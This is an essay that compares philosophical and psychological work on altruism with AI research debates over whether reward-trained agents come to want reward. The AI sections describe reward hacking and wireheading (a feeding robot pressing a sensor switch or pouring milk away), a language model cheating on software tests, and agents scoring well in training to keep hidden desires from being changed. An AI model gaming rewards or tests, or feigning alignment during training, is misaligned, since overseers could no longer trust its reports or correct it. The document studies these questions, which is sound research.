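In the best-known experiment (Batson et al., *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?*, 1981), 44 female students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. It was actually a recorded performance. After her second trial, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the research assistant suggested that the student watching might take her place.

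The researchers told some students that if they declined to help, they could leave, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. They also gave each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers were either very similar to those the student had given weeks before or very different. Earlier work had suggested that people feel more empathy for someone who resembles them.

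If empathy makes people help only to end their own discomfort, those who feel it should leave when leaving is easy. But leaving won't satisfy them if empathy makes them want Elaine to stop suffering. Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* reports that among the students who were free to leave, 18% of those with low empathy and 91% of those with high empathy offered to take the shocks. If the four groups were of equal size, those percentages represent two of eleven students and ten of eleven.

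Students with low empathy helped more readily when they had to keep watching, presumably because helping was then the easiest way to stop the unpleasantness. Those with high empathy helped whether or not they could leave. Macmillan's *People Help When Either Empathy or the Cost of Not Helping* describes this pattern, which Batson had predicted.

Groups this small can easily give a chance result, but Batson's team ran six experiments of this type, with two ways of making escape easy and two kinds of need. Most gave the same pattern. The exception was a version in which the researchers told students that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt a good deal of empathy then tended to leave if they could. This is compatible with altruism, since a person can want to help and want even more to avoid pain. But a hedonist would have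 expected it too, so this version doesn't help to decide between the two explanations.

The original reasoning had a gap, because someone who walks out of the room may go on thinking about Elaine. People with strong empathy may expect this and help her in order to spare themselves those thoughts. Stocks and colleagues designed an experiment to close this gap by varying how easily participants expected to forget a suffering person, and it largely succeeded.

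### Rival explanations of the helping

People who feel empathy might also help more because they fear disapproval. They may think that others will blame them especially for ignoring someone who arouses empathy, and so help purely to protect themselves. In 1986 Fultz, Batson and colleagues asked students to read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who was hoping to make a friend. They told some to imagine how she felt and others to focus objectively on her writing technique. Then they offered each student an unexpected chance to spend time with her.

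Some students had good reason to think their decision was secret. They believed nobody else would read Janet's notes, they returned their answers in sealed envelopes, and they understood that Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. Other students knew that both the experimenter and Janet would find out if they said no. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more of their time in both conditions, so fear of what other people might think doesn't explain the effect.

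Guilt and self-image are harder to rule out, because a person knows what she decided even when nobody else does. She may help to avoid feeling ashamed, or to be able to think of herself as kind. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, count both among the egoistic explanations that compete with their hypothesis. In a 1990 experiment by Dovidio and colleagues, each participant concentrated on one of two problems that a young woman faced. Empathy made participants more likely to help with that problem in particular. Someone who only wanted to think well of herself could presumably have done so by helping with either. But she might also feel guiltiest about the problem she had just been imagining, so the result weakens the case for guilt and self-image without ruling them out.

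Batson's group ran further experiments to test these and other egoistic explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the evidence appears to go against each of them, although some researchers remain unconvinced.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised a different challenge in 1997. Their three studies suggested that empathy has no independent effect on helping, and that people help because they feel at one with the person in need. If helpers really lost track of the difference between themselves and others, the distinction between egoism and altruism would no longer apply. But the overlapping circles Cialdini used to measure oneness don't show that helpers lose track of this difference, and the philosopher Joshua May has remarked that a person who believed he existed in two separate bodies would be delusional. Batson and colleagues also found faults in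 the studies' methods, and in two experiments designed to avoid those faults, empathy again increased helping.

In a preregistered online study of 680 people, McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) tested the basic link between empathy and helping and found clear support for it. This makes it unlikely that the link was an accident of small samples, but it doesn't show what the helpers wanted.

Batson concluded in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for the results, so people must sometimes be altruistic. This argument by elimination works only if the list of alternative explanations is complete, and Batson's had gaps. One was fear of divine punishment, which secrecy does not remove. The others are not egoistic. People may have an intrinsic desire to act fairly or to follow the customs of their community, and Batson admitted that there was no clear evidence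 either way about moral principles. Gęsiarz and Crockett add that some helping may come from fixed responses that evolved because they led to reproductive success. If so, the helper may not be acting on any intrinsic desire.

The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against hedonism than for altruism. Hedonism would be false even if people helped out of fairness, custom or a fixed response, because each of these moves people without promising them pleasure. If students can help a stranger for something other than their own comfort, there is no general reason to think that a father must be after the warm feeling he gets from caring for his child. He may be after it anyway, since the students' motives towards Elaine over half an hour are little evidence of why a particular parent cares for a child for eighteen years.

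These experiments also don't show where the students' concern came from. The students had been thanked, praised and scolded for some two decades before they met Elaine, and may have learned their concern that way. Toddlers have had less time to learn from such treatment, yet in Warneken's studies they would interrupt their play with a new toy to pick up something an adult had dropped. They helped even when their parents were out of the room, and a material reward for helping seems to have weakened their motive to help. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these studies control for egoistic motives much less carefully than Batson's did, and that the children may have been rewarded for helping before the studies.

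### Garson's two kinds of hedonism

Suppose they had earned such rewards, and pleasure had taught them to help. Garson argues that concluding from this that they help for pleasure would confuse two views that people have called hedonism.

*Inferential hedonism*, the traditional view, holds that people want things other than pleasure only because they believe that getting them will bring pleasure. *Reinforcement hedonism* holds that people can have intrinsic desires for anything, including someone else's welfare, but that each such desire lasts only because of its association with pleasure, whether or not they believe that the association exists.

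Suppose a new father starts with a faint wish for his daughter to thrive. He is pleased when she puts on weight and when she first laughs, and each time the wish grows a little stronger. After a few months it is strong enough to get him out of bed. An inferential hedonist would say that he gets up because he expects more pleasure. A reinforcement hedonist can say that pleasure has strengthened his original wish without changing its object, which is still for his daughter to thrive. On this view, he could refuse the pill in the deception test, because being happily deceived would not give him what he wants.

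His concern would be altruistic even though pleasure had sustained it. It would also be costly care if he would get up on a night when he expected only cold and tiredness. Garson can therefore agree with Butler that people want things other than pleasure, and with Bentham that pleasure governs what they want.

A desire can be associated with pleasure because fulfilling it is pleasant or because just imagining its fulfilment is. Garson needs the second kind of association because people can hold on to desires they never fulfil, such as a monk's lifelong desire for sex. It also applies to the dying man who puts money aside for his small children, since he may enjoy picturing them as prosperous adults.

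Garson's evidence comes from Anthony Dickinson, one of the psychologists behind the lever-pressing experiments with rats. Dickinson thinks that animals have a system of goals and beliefs alongside an older system of reflexes and habits, and that pleasure and pain keep the goals in line with the body's needs. In one experiment, he let a rat drink sugar water and made it ill some hours later. The next time, the rat still went after the sugar water, but felt sick as soon as it tasted it and quickly lost interest. On Dickinson's account, the rat's goal was the sugar water, and the bad experience made the rat value it less.

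An inferential hedonist can explain the same behaviour. Perhaps the rat only ever wanted pleasure, and learned from the second drink that sugar water no longer provides it. Garson accepts this, and argues that Dickinson's work supports reinforcement hedonism once other evidence has ruled out inferential hedonism. He relies mainly on Sober and Wilson to rule it out, but their argument is open to Stich's objection. Batson's experiments probably give him firmer support.

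Garson also admits that he has no argument that only pleasure sustains intrinsic desires. He says that his view would face a problem if pleasure merely accompanied the strengthening of desire because both had the same cause. But altruism with a hedonic origin requires only that pleasure sometimes strengthens a desire for another's welfare without becoming the object of that desire. The same reasoning would apply if the brain's reward signal strengthened the desire instead, since a signal that strengthens a desire need not be its object.

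But reinforcement can only strengthen a desire that already exists. Garson allows that some desires may be innate and that others may begin as means and become ends, but he doesn't explain how a means would become an end. So an inferential hedonist could accept that pleasure strengthens desires and still deny that the father's wish for his daughter to thrive was ever more than a means.

Whether reinforcement hedonism counts as hedonism is partly a matter of taste. LaFollette, who suggested a similar distinction in 1988, didn't consider it hedonism. Garson does, because it makes concern for others depend on how that concern affects one's own feelings. The father may get up on any given night purely for his daughter's sake. But if neither her progress nor the thought of it gave him any pleasure for months, then on Garson's view he would gradually stop wanting her to thrive.

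Garson argues that Sober and Wilson's reasoning can't be extended to show that natural selection would have avoided leaving children dependent on their parents' pleasure in this way. Sober and Wilson could treat the two kinds of parent they compared as equally efficient because both used the same machinery and differed only in what they wanted. A brain that sustained its desires without pleasure would need different machinery, and nobody knows how efficient that would be.

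## What "maximising reward" means for a learner

AI researchers have argued about reward much as philosophers have argued about pleasure. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". If a parent's brain learns like this, it can seem to follow that she wants the signal and that her baby matters to her only as a source of it. Whether this does follow depends on which of three different claims people mean by "maximise".

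1. *Training selects policies that earn reward.* Actions that led to reward become more likely, so training tends to end with a policy that earns a lot of it.
2. *The trained agent behaves as if it maximised reward.* Someone who knew the reward function could predict what the agent will do by working out which action would bring the most reward.
3. *The trained agent wants reward.* Reward is its only intrinsic desire, and it wants other things only as means to reward.

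Suppose that for months a father has received reward each time he fed his daughter at night. The reward has made him more likely to get up, and a neighbour who knew his reward function might be able to predict every feed. But we couldn't tell from either of these what he wants. He could want the reward, or want his daughter to be fed, which has so far always brought the reward.

Only the claim that the agent wants nothing but reward for its own sake rules out intrinsic concern for others. The claim about behaviour would nearly rule out such concern if it covered every situation the agent could face. A parent who always took the pill when offered it in the deception test might still care about her child, but her care would never outweigh the signal. If the claim about behaviour covers only ordinary nights, it is compatible with any amount of care.

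### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, denies that agents trained by reward will generally want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a reward optimiser as an agent that chooses reward over the task, as in the deception test. An agent can fit this definition without explicitly representing reward.

In his main example, someone goes out for pizza with friends and takes a bite. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and a process called *credit assignment* identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. These might include the thoughts that seeing friends will be fun and that the pizza shop is nearby, and the routine for getting out a wallet at the till. None of these is about reward, and strengthening them doesn't change that.

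If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too. After enough such meals, they might come to want reward for its own sake. Turner considers this the most direct way to become a reward optimiser, but sees no general reason to expect a learner to start out with such thoughts. On his account, a father who gets up because he thinks his daughter is hungry becomes more inclined to get up for that reason.

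The mathematics of the simplest methods supports part of this. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if reward followed them. Suppose a parent's policy contains one adjustable number, θ, and she gets up with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Each time she gets up, the method adds this amount to θ:

α × R × (1 − p)

R is the reward that followed, and α is the learning rate. If θ starts at 0, she gets up half the time. With α = 0.5 and R = 4, the first feed adds 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1 to θ, which raises p to about 0.73. The second adds about 0.54, which raises p to about 0.82.

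In this formula, R only affects the size of the step. The policy doesn't use R when it chooses an action, and the formula doesn't give it a desire for R. A neural network has many numbers like θ, and the method changes each one according to how it affected the probability of the action the network took.

The formula doesn't rule out a desire for reward either. Turner originally claimed in his essay that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but he withdrew this claim in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. In the revised essay, he accepts that training could create a new motive by connecting a prediction of reward to an action. He regards this as only one way an agent's desires could develop.

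Turner also answers several arguments for expecting reward optimisers. One is that theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that if such a guarantee applied to people, it could force them to become drug addicts. Suppose a drug were extremely rewarding but available only on the other side of the world. An algorithm that kept passing value back from each state to the states leading to it would eventually send the learner to get the drug. Real learners avoid this because they don't try everything, and an AI that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

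The fact that training selects agents for getting reward doesn't show that it will produce agents that pursue reward. Turner points out that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without making them pursue genetic fitness. Training also selects for anything that coincides with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

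Finally, Turner argues that an intelligent agent would protect the desires it already has. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. The robot works out that if it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to do so again. If it wants the rubbish put away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that wanted button presses would stop tidying. Turner thinks this is also why people who care about things such as their dogs usually avoid *wireheading*, which means getting reward by interfering with its source.

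His claim is about what agents will mainly want. He expects intelligent agents to have some weaker desire for reward as well, and he can't rule out that some will desire it strongly. He thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza without the pleasure. By his own definition, those people are reward optimisers about pizza, though they might not be about their children.

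In September 2023, Turner added a note saying that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO, which developers have used to train chat systems. This limits how much the essay can show about parents, who often plan.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2017 project that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, replied that there is good reason to expect training to produce agents that pursue reward. Once a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to do the task. Training favours policies that earn more, so over time it should favour aiming at reward.

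This argument requires that doing the task as intended sometimes fails to maximise reward during training. Christiano thinks this will happen, because preventing it would take extraordinary effort. Suppose people judge a system's answers to 100 questions, and on 4 of them they prefer a wrong answer. A system that always tries to answer correctly earns 96, while one that predicts the judges' preferences earns 100. These 4 questions come up in ordinary training, so Christiano doesn't think the system has to explore anything unusual to find the difference.

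Something similar could happen to a parent. Babies can look settled when they are ill and cry when nothing is wrong. If the parent's reward depends on how the baby looks, a policy of making the baby look settled would earn slightly more reward than one of keeping it well.

Christiano also answered the objection that training can't strengthen thoughts about reward in a policy that never has them. He pointed out that the language model GPT-3 presumably began training with no grasp of what words mean, yet acquired one through training. Turner replied that a model trained on text receives the correct next word, whereas a model trained on reward receives only a measure of how well its action turned out. He also said that a network has to represent whatever it needs to choose its actions. A network that learns to run a maze must distinguish exits from walls, but it needn't represent the part of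 the computer that holds the reward.

Christiano and Turner were closer than their conclusions suggest. Christiano accepted that training doesn't find the best possible policy and that his argument isn't a theorem. Turner accepted that a policy's higher reward might be a good reason to expect it to emerge, but said this didn't explain how it would emerge.

Christiano's argument is most convincing when the errors in the reward are frequent and predictable, because a system gains little from judges' mistakes that are rare or that it can't predict. Even in the example with 100 questions, the successful system doesn't necessarily want reward, since a system that wanted the judges' approval would also score 100. But neither system would care about the person asking the question, and training would favour both over one that did.

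### Algorithms that plan

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that many algorithms do optimise reward, especially those that plan. For example, a board-game program might search every continuation to the end of the game and choose the move that leads to the best result. Turner agrees that such a program optimises reward, and says the same of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition.

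Turner and Gwern disagree about AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go that searches ahead and then uses a trained network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Turner thinks the program depends heavily on these estimates, which past reward has shaped, so it might be pursuing something that used to accompany reward, such as capturing pieces. Gwern replies that with enough searching the program corrects the network's mistakes. He points out that Go programs that search this way give up territory when they are ahead to make sure of winning, since they get the same reward however large the win.

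This is good evidence that such programs follow reward more closely than they follow territory. It can't show whether they pursue the reward or the win, because the reward in these games comes from winning.

The same uncertainty applies to a parent who plans, because on an ordinary night the same choice serves both her child's good and her own reward.

Gwern also argued in 2024 that Turner's claim fails even when restricted to model-free methods, because a model-free method can produce an agent that plans. In a simple example, a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever. If the rewards are then swapped, it keeps pulling the left lever, and it takes a long time to unlearn this even if training resumes.

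A network that receives a record of its past rewards can learn to adapt to changes in where the reward is, even after training has stopped and its connections no longer change. If the reward moves from one lever to the other, the network might pull the wrong lever five times and then switch, because training has given it a way to work out where the reward is. A model-free method can therefore produce behaviour that follows reward very closely. But the network's only task is to get reward, so the example can't show that it would choose reward over some other task.

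In the same discussion, a participant who had researched dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward, argued that people do aim at reward but do it badly. On this view, a parent might refuse the pill because she imagines the hungry child so vividly that the image outweighs all the contentment she could expect. People who estimate future reward better should then be more willing to take the pill. Another participant doubted this, because some very rational and capable people choose what they care about over reward.

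### Hubinger's reply

The AI researcher Evan Hubinger accepted that trained agents may not want reward but denied that this was news. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which he and several colleagues published in 2019, is about trained models that themselves pursue a goal. That goal could differ from the ones developers used to select the model, according to the introduction to an interview with Hubinger on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety. Hubinger told Turner that the paper was extremely explicit that nobody knew how to get an agent that really optimises a specified reward function. He thought that by 2022 most serious alignment researchers understood this.

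In a later comment on his essay, Turner described a workshop at which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, was incredulous that anyone would deny that reinforcement learning trains agents to maximise reward. A reader suggested that the two had misunderstood each other, since Bengio might have meant what the training process aims at, while Turner meant what the trained policy aims at. Turner was fairly certain that Bengio also meant trained policies.

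Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, wrote that he could repeat the terms of the 2019 paper but didn't understand them until he read Turner. He later clarified that agents might still turn out to want reward. He thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and gives a language model's cheating on software tests as a real example. He concludes from the essay that claims of reward-seeking need evidence because they aren't true by definition.

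The 2019 paper also described how behaviour during training could be misleading. Suppose an agent wants something other than reward and understands that training will change it if it scores badly. It then has a reason to score well to keep its present desires. It would behave as if it maximised reward although it didn't want reward for its own sake.

This seems to contradict Turner's example of the robot, which protects its desires by avoiding reward from the button. Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might work, explained that the two examples assume different kinds of learning. If training keeps or discards whole policies according to their scores, as evolution does with animals, an agent can preserve its desires by scoring as high as possible. If training strengthens particular desires as the agent acts on them, as Byrnes thinks the brain does, the agent can preserve its desires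 by avoiding rewards for anything else. A parent who turned down an addictive drug because it might make her neglect her baby would be protecting her desires in this second way.

### Do all human desires come from reward?

Turner uses humans as part of his evidence, since they learn from reward but most don't seem to want mainly reward. Christiano thought this was weak evidence because the brain does a lot besides searching for policies that get reward. For example, he said the details of people's desire for their children's success, and of their fear of death, fit poorly with the theory that all human desires come from reinforcement learning on an intrinsic reward.

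He didn't explain which details he meant, but fear of death suggests one. People can't have learned this fear from experiencing death. Parents likewise hope for things they have never experienced, such as a baby's happy old age. Some of these will happen only after the parents have died, too late to reward them.

This is a problem for the theory that people want only the kinds of events that have already rewarded them. It is less of a problem for Garson's reinforcement hedonism, because good news about a boy's health or schooling could strengthen his mother's wish for him to do well throughout his life. But the reward was as closely tied to hearing good news as to his doing well, so a defender of reinforcement hedonism still has to explain why she came to want him to do well and not just to hear good news.

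Christiano's remark is about where desires come from. If he is right, parents didn't learn all of their concern from reward, and some of it may be built in by other means. This wouldn't show that reward can't teach anyone to care.

Byrnes replied that the brain can do many other things and still be a reinforcement learner. For example, a program for a model-based learner also has a part that learns to predict what will happen, a part that calculates the reward, and other parts. He thinks the brain is roughly like this, though he calls it a conjecture and expects the psychologist Steven Pinker to object strongly. He accepts that some of the brain's circuits, such as those that regulate heart rate, don't learn at all. He also thinks people's reward functions are complicated, involving friendship as well as hunger and sex, and are a very large influence on what people want, but not the only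 one.

A reward function that includes friendship could also include something about children, so Byrnes's reply gives reinforcement learning a plausible way to produce the desire for their success. But it doesn't explain the details that troubled Christiano. It also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any desire will fit if one can add freely to the reward function. One participant in the discussion suggested describing people as maximising a sum that includes their children's success, their own survival, status and novelty, but this doesn't specify which signs of a child's success the brain would use to calculate the reward.

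### When reward and the task come apart

Suppose developers train a robot to feed a baby. A sensor in the cot gives the robot a reward of 1 whenever it registers a feed. The sensor is right on all 1,000 occasions during training, and the robot never touches it. After training, the robot might want the baby to be fed, or it might want the reward. It might want neither and hold out a bottle whenever it hears crying. It would have earned 1,000 in each case, so its score doesn't show which is true. Byrnes thinks a learner in this position could come to want the task, the reward or both, and that it is hard to predict which.

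The robot then discovers a switch under the cot that makes the sensor register ten feeds at once. It can get a reward of 1 by feeding the baby, or 10 by pressing the switch and leaving the baby hungry. It will press the switch if it wants reward, but not if it wants the baby to be fed.

On Turner's view, the robot will probably keep feeding the baby. He assumes that it didn't press the switch during training, and that by the time it can reach the switch, it understands how pressing it would change its desires. In a similar case he discussed with Christiano, an agent has learned to seek raspberries worth 1 and could enter a maze to get a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that getting the blueberry would make it want blueberries instead, so it never enters the maze, and because it learns only from what it does, the blueberry can't change its desires.

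Another participant objected that an agent clever enough to predict this change could also predict the reward, and that EfficientZero, an existing planning program, would seek the blueberry. Someone else replied that a planner can choose actions using a learned value function that differs from the reward it predicts. Both kinds of planner are possible, so the outcome depends on how the developers build the robot.

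Christiano would object mainly to the assumption that the sensor is perfect. He calls a perfect match between reward and the task an extremely strong condition, and doubts that without it, limited exploration would lead an agent to pursue the task instead of the reward. Suppose the sensor detects only whether the bottle is empty, and the baby refuses to drink on 20 of the 1,000 occasions. A robot that wants the baby to be fed gets a total reward of 980. A robot that wants reward pours the milk away on those 20 occasions and gets 1,000. Training would then favour the robot that wants reward, which would also press the switch. Byrnes replied to a similar objection that training can favour a policy for reasons other than its score, so a small difference in reward might not determine which robot training produces.

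The result is clearer if the robot has to explore. Suppose it learns a value for each action, and during training it presses the switch at random on 1% of occasions. Over 500 occasions, the chance of at least one press is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. With a learning rate of 0.5, one press raises the estimated value of the switch from 0 to 5, while the value of feeding is 1. If the robot picks the action with the higher value, it will then choose the switch. Turner accepts that an agent forced to wirehead would become one that seeks to wirehead.

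| What happens in training | What the robot does when it can press the switch | Whose argument supports this |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is always right and the robot never presses the switch | Probably keeps feeding the baby | Turner; Byrnes thinks it possible |
| The sensor makes mistakes that the robot can predict | Probably presses it | Christiano |
| The robot learns to plan by predicted reward | Presses it | Gwern |
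| The robot has to try every action | Presses it again after trying it | Turner and Byrnes both accept this |

Human parents partly fit several rows. They don't try everything, and they can foresee what some temptations would do to them, as Turner's argument requires. But the signs that a baby is well are often wrong, so parents also face the mismatch Christiano relies on. If many parents would still refuse the pill, either this mismatch affects brains less than he expects it to affect AI systems, or some of the parents' concern comes from something other than reward learning.

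An agent can protect bad desires as well as good ones. A father who had learned to want only quiet would have the same reason to avoid experiences that might make him care about the baby. Byrnes is glad that an AI might be able to permanently avoid wireheading, but very unhappy that it might fix its desires in place before they are exactly what its developers intended.

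## The argument that self-regarding reward unlearns concern

Suppose a father's only rewards are food, warmth, quiet and rest. He might still start out with a little concern for his baby, perhaps because a hungry baby reminds him of being hungry. There is a simple argument that he would lose this concern as he learned.

1. What a learner values comes to match the reward that follows.
2. Another's welfare brings the learner no reward of its own.
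3. Helping costs the learner something, such as food, sleep or effort.
4. So if a learner comes to care about another by accident, further learning removes the concern, and the learner stops helping.

The argument doesn't assume that the father wants reward. Even if Turner is right that reward shapes desires without becoming their object, a lack of reward could still gradually eliminate a desire.

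The cost matters because someone who has lost concern for another person may still help them. A father who no longer cared whether the baby ate might still feed it if feeding took no effort. If he had to lose sleep to do it, he would have a reason to stay in bed.

### Millidge's case for empathy by default

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, thinks that even a learner with purely selfish rewards can come to care about others. He argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that mammals didn't need to evolve a special capacity for such care, because it follows from the way their brains learn about reward.

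An animal can't try every situation, so it has to estimate how rewarding new ones will be from those it has experienced. Millidge calls the part of the brain that does this a *learnt reward model*. (One commenter pointed out that what he describes is closer to a value function, but the argument works for either.) The model's input is the brain's representation of a situation, a pattern of activity that is similar for similar situations.

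"I am eating" and "she is eating" are similar, since both involve food, chewing and hunger going away. Millidge points out that a brain would need at least twice the storage and twice the experience to keep one set of concepts for itself and another for everybody else. A brain that shares its concepts will represent the two meals in similar ways. Its reward model has learned that its own meals are good, and will therefore give some value to hers too. If this value lasted, it could support costly care, because it would move the learner to help her eat even though the learner got nothing from it.

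Millidge's theory predicts more empathy towards those who resemble the learner, and people do empathise more with their own group and with closely related species. But evolution would probably have favoured helping relatives and allies through any mechanism, so this pattern doesn't favour his in particular. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), which began as a master's thesis, offers some support for the claim about shared representations. It reports that, under certain conditions, small neural networks in a simple game came to represent themselves and others in overlapping ways. Millidge's critics mostly accept that such overlap exists but doubt that it would keep motivating anyone.

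### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes answered Millidge in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) by comparing tofu and feta. The two look alike, and people pick up both with a fork, but nobody likes feta because they like tofu. Adults know the foods are different and form a separate opinion of each. "Me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu" are also easy to tell apart, because I taste the food and feel full afterwards only in the first case. A brain needs to represent this difference to predict what will happen next. Once it does, it can learn that one situation brings reward and the other doesn't.

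Byrnes worked through a numerical example in a discussion with Marc Carauleanu that followed Carauleanu's talk *Towards empathy in RL agents and beyond*. Carauleanu hopes to make AI systems more empathetic by increasing the overlap between their representations of themselves and of others. In the example, a learner values eating a cookie at 10, and each cookie it eats brings a reward of 10, so this estimate is correct. Because of the overlap, it values Joe's eating a cookie at 2, but Joe's cookie brings the learner a reward of 0.

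Byrnes doesn't specify a learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the formula V ← V + α(r − V) gives the following results.

- When Joe eats his first cookie, the prediction error is 0 − 2 = −2, and the value falls to 2 − 0.2 = 1.8.
- When he eats his second, the error is −1.8, and the value falls to 1.62.
- Each further cookie removes a tenth of what remains. The value is about 0.7 after ten cookies and 0.24 after twenty.

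The value of the learner's own cookies stays at 10 throughout. If handing Joe a cookie takes 1 unit of effort, the learner will stop after the seventh, however much Joe enjoys them, because the value of giving him one has dropped to 0.96.

Byrnes accepts that there may be some spillover at first, so that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But he thinks the effect on motivation "doesn't even last five minutes, let alone a lifetime".

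He also accepts that the overlap in concepts is permanent, so the learner will still know that Joe likes cookies. It could use this knowledge to please Joe or to overcharge him. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a design for artificial agents that observe only their own rewards. An agent can use a model of its own reward to estimate another's if both have the same reward function. How the agent uses this estimate in learning is a separate matter, which the paper calls the motivational part of empathy.

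### Ways the concern might survive

The learner in the cookie example can tell who is eating. Suppose its value for a cookie has two parts, 2 for someone eating it and 8 more if the learner is the eater. Joe's first cookie lowers the shared part to 1.8. The learner then expects 9.8 from its own next cookie, gets 10, and raises both parts slightly. Over many cookies, the shared part approaches 0 and the other part approaches 10.

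A learner that couldn't represent who was eating would have only the shared part. If it and Joe ate equally often, the value would hover around 5 for either one's cookie and never settle at 0. So a coarse enough representation does prevent the unlearning. But this learner would be as content to watch Joe eat as to eat, and might well starve. Whether it would care about Joe is also doubtful, since it has no concept of Joe as someone else.

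Errors could also be too small or too harmless to correct. Byrnes still cringes when he sees someone punched in the stomach. He suggests that the brain learns very little from such false alarms, because tensing for no reason does almost no harm, while failing to tense before a real blow could be serious. If false alarms had a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1, a value of 2 would fall only to 1.96 after twenty of them, and to about 0.74 after a thousand.

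This may explain cringing, but cringing doesn't help anyone. A commenter on Millidge's essay observed that a flinch might persist because it is harmless, whereas changing one's plans to avoid the flinch loses enough reward for learning to correct it. Byrnes adds that the brain uses far more neurons, by his guess about 10,000 times as many, to judge whether a thought is good or bad than to decide whether to cringe. The brain should therefore be better at distinguishing someone else's reward from its own when it judges thoughts than when it decides whether to cringe.

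Carauleanu suggested that attitudes to risk might protect empathy when little is at stake. Monkeys tend to gamble when the prize is a small amount of juice, so a learner might bet on the slim chance that the cookie it sees will be its own. Byrnes replied with the example of someone who loves chocolate chip cookies but doesn't care for peanut butter ones. If the label says peanut butter, and a trusted friend who has just eaten one agrees, this person won't take one on the chance that it's chocolate chip. People are even more certain about whether they or their friends are the ones eating.

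Carauleanu was unsure about his suggestion, and it would protect only weak concern. A learner that ignored every error smaller than 0.5 would stop unlearning after Joe's fourteenth cookie, leaving a value of about 0.46. It might pass Joe the salt, but it wouldn't get up for a night feed that reduced its comfort by 3 units.

Scarce experience protects concern slightly better. Many parents never see their child become dangerously ill, and one such event would lower a value of 2 only to 1.8. However, people don't have to learn each case separately. Byrnes notes that a child who expects feta to taste like tofu can drop the expectation as soon as someone explains that it is a different food. Similarly, a learner that had seen enough of other people's cookies, hugs and blankets might conclude that nothing that happens to others brings it reward, and apply this to illness before encountering a case.

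A learner can also stop getting new experience when it stops helping. If it sees Joe eat only when it hands him a cookie, the value stays at 0.96 once it has stopped. It would start helping again if the effort fell from 1 to 0.5, but each favour would then lower the value further.

Finally, if developers stopped training the learner after Joe's fifth cookie, the value would stay at about 1.18, and the learner would keep exerting 1 unit of effort to give him more. This is an exception to the argument, but it depends on training ending before it has corrected the mistake. Even then, a network can adapt without further training, as in Gwern's example of the two levers.

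### Experiments on rodents

Kashtelyan, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Observation of reward delivery to a conspecific modulates dopamine release*, ran something close to the cookie example with rats. They measured dopamine in rats while sugar pellets went to the rat itself, to another rat behind a wire mesh or to an empty chamber. According to the summary in *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* (Vázquez, Schneider and Roesch, 2022), when the other rat got the pellets, the watching rats at first made more of the high-pitched calls that go with pleasant events. After several pellets, they made more of the lower calls that go with unpleasant ones. Dopamine release followed the same course.

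Byrnes would expect the early pleasure and its quick disappearance. But the formula only brings the value down to 0, and the rats seem to have come to dislike watching, perhaps because they were frustrated at getting nothing. The early dopamine also may not have been a response to the other rat's good fortune, since a rat that sees a pellet arrive might hope to get it.

A later experiment, reported in *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, separated these possibilities better. A sound signalled that a pellet was coming, and then a light showed which rat would receive it. Dopamine rose at the sound and fell back to its earlier level when the light indicated the other rat. This supports Byrnes's claim that animals can easily tell their own reward from someone else's.

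Other results suggest that another's welfare brings rodents some reward. According to *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents*, mice would rather give another mouse food than give it none, even when neither choice feeds them. Mice and rats also prefer feeding themselves and a companion to feeding only themselves, but for mice this preference disappears if the companion is a toy. *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats* reports that a reward to another rat can make a rat learn about a new signal, much as its own reward would. If another animal's food were not itself rewarding to them, any value carried over from their own meals should have faded during the weeks they had presumably spent living with other animals.

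Rats will also give up sugar to spare each other pain. Vázquez and colleagues describe a task in which pressing a lever always brought sugar, but after certain sounds it also gave another rat a shock. Rats pressed less often and more slowly after those sounds. They still cared far more about shocks to themselves. In a related task, rats froze when they heard that another rat was about to be shocked, so freezing may account for part of the change in pressing.

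Some of this sensitivity to others' pain seems to come from a rat's own experience. *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats* found that rats that had been shocked themselves froze more when another rat was shocked. A rat in pain hears its own squeaks, so squeaks may come to evoke pain even when another rat makes them. This resembles Millidge's account, in which feelings about oneself spread to others.

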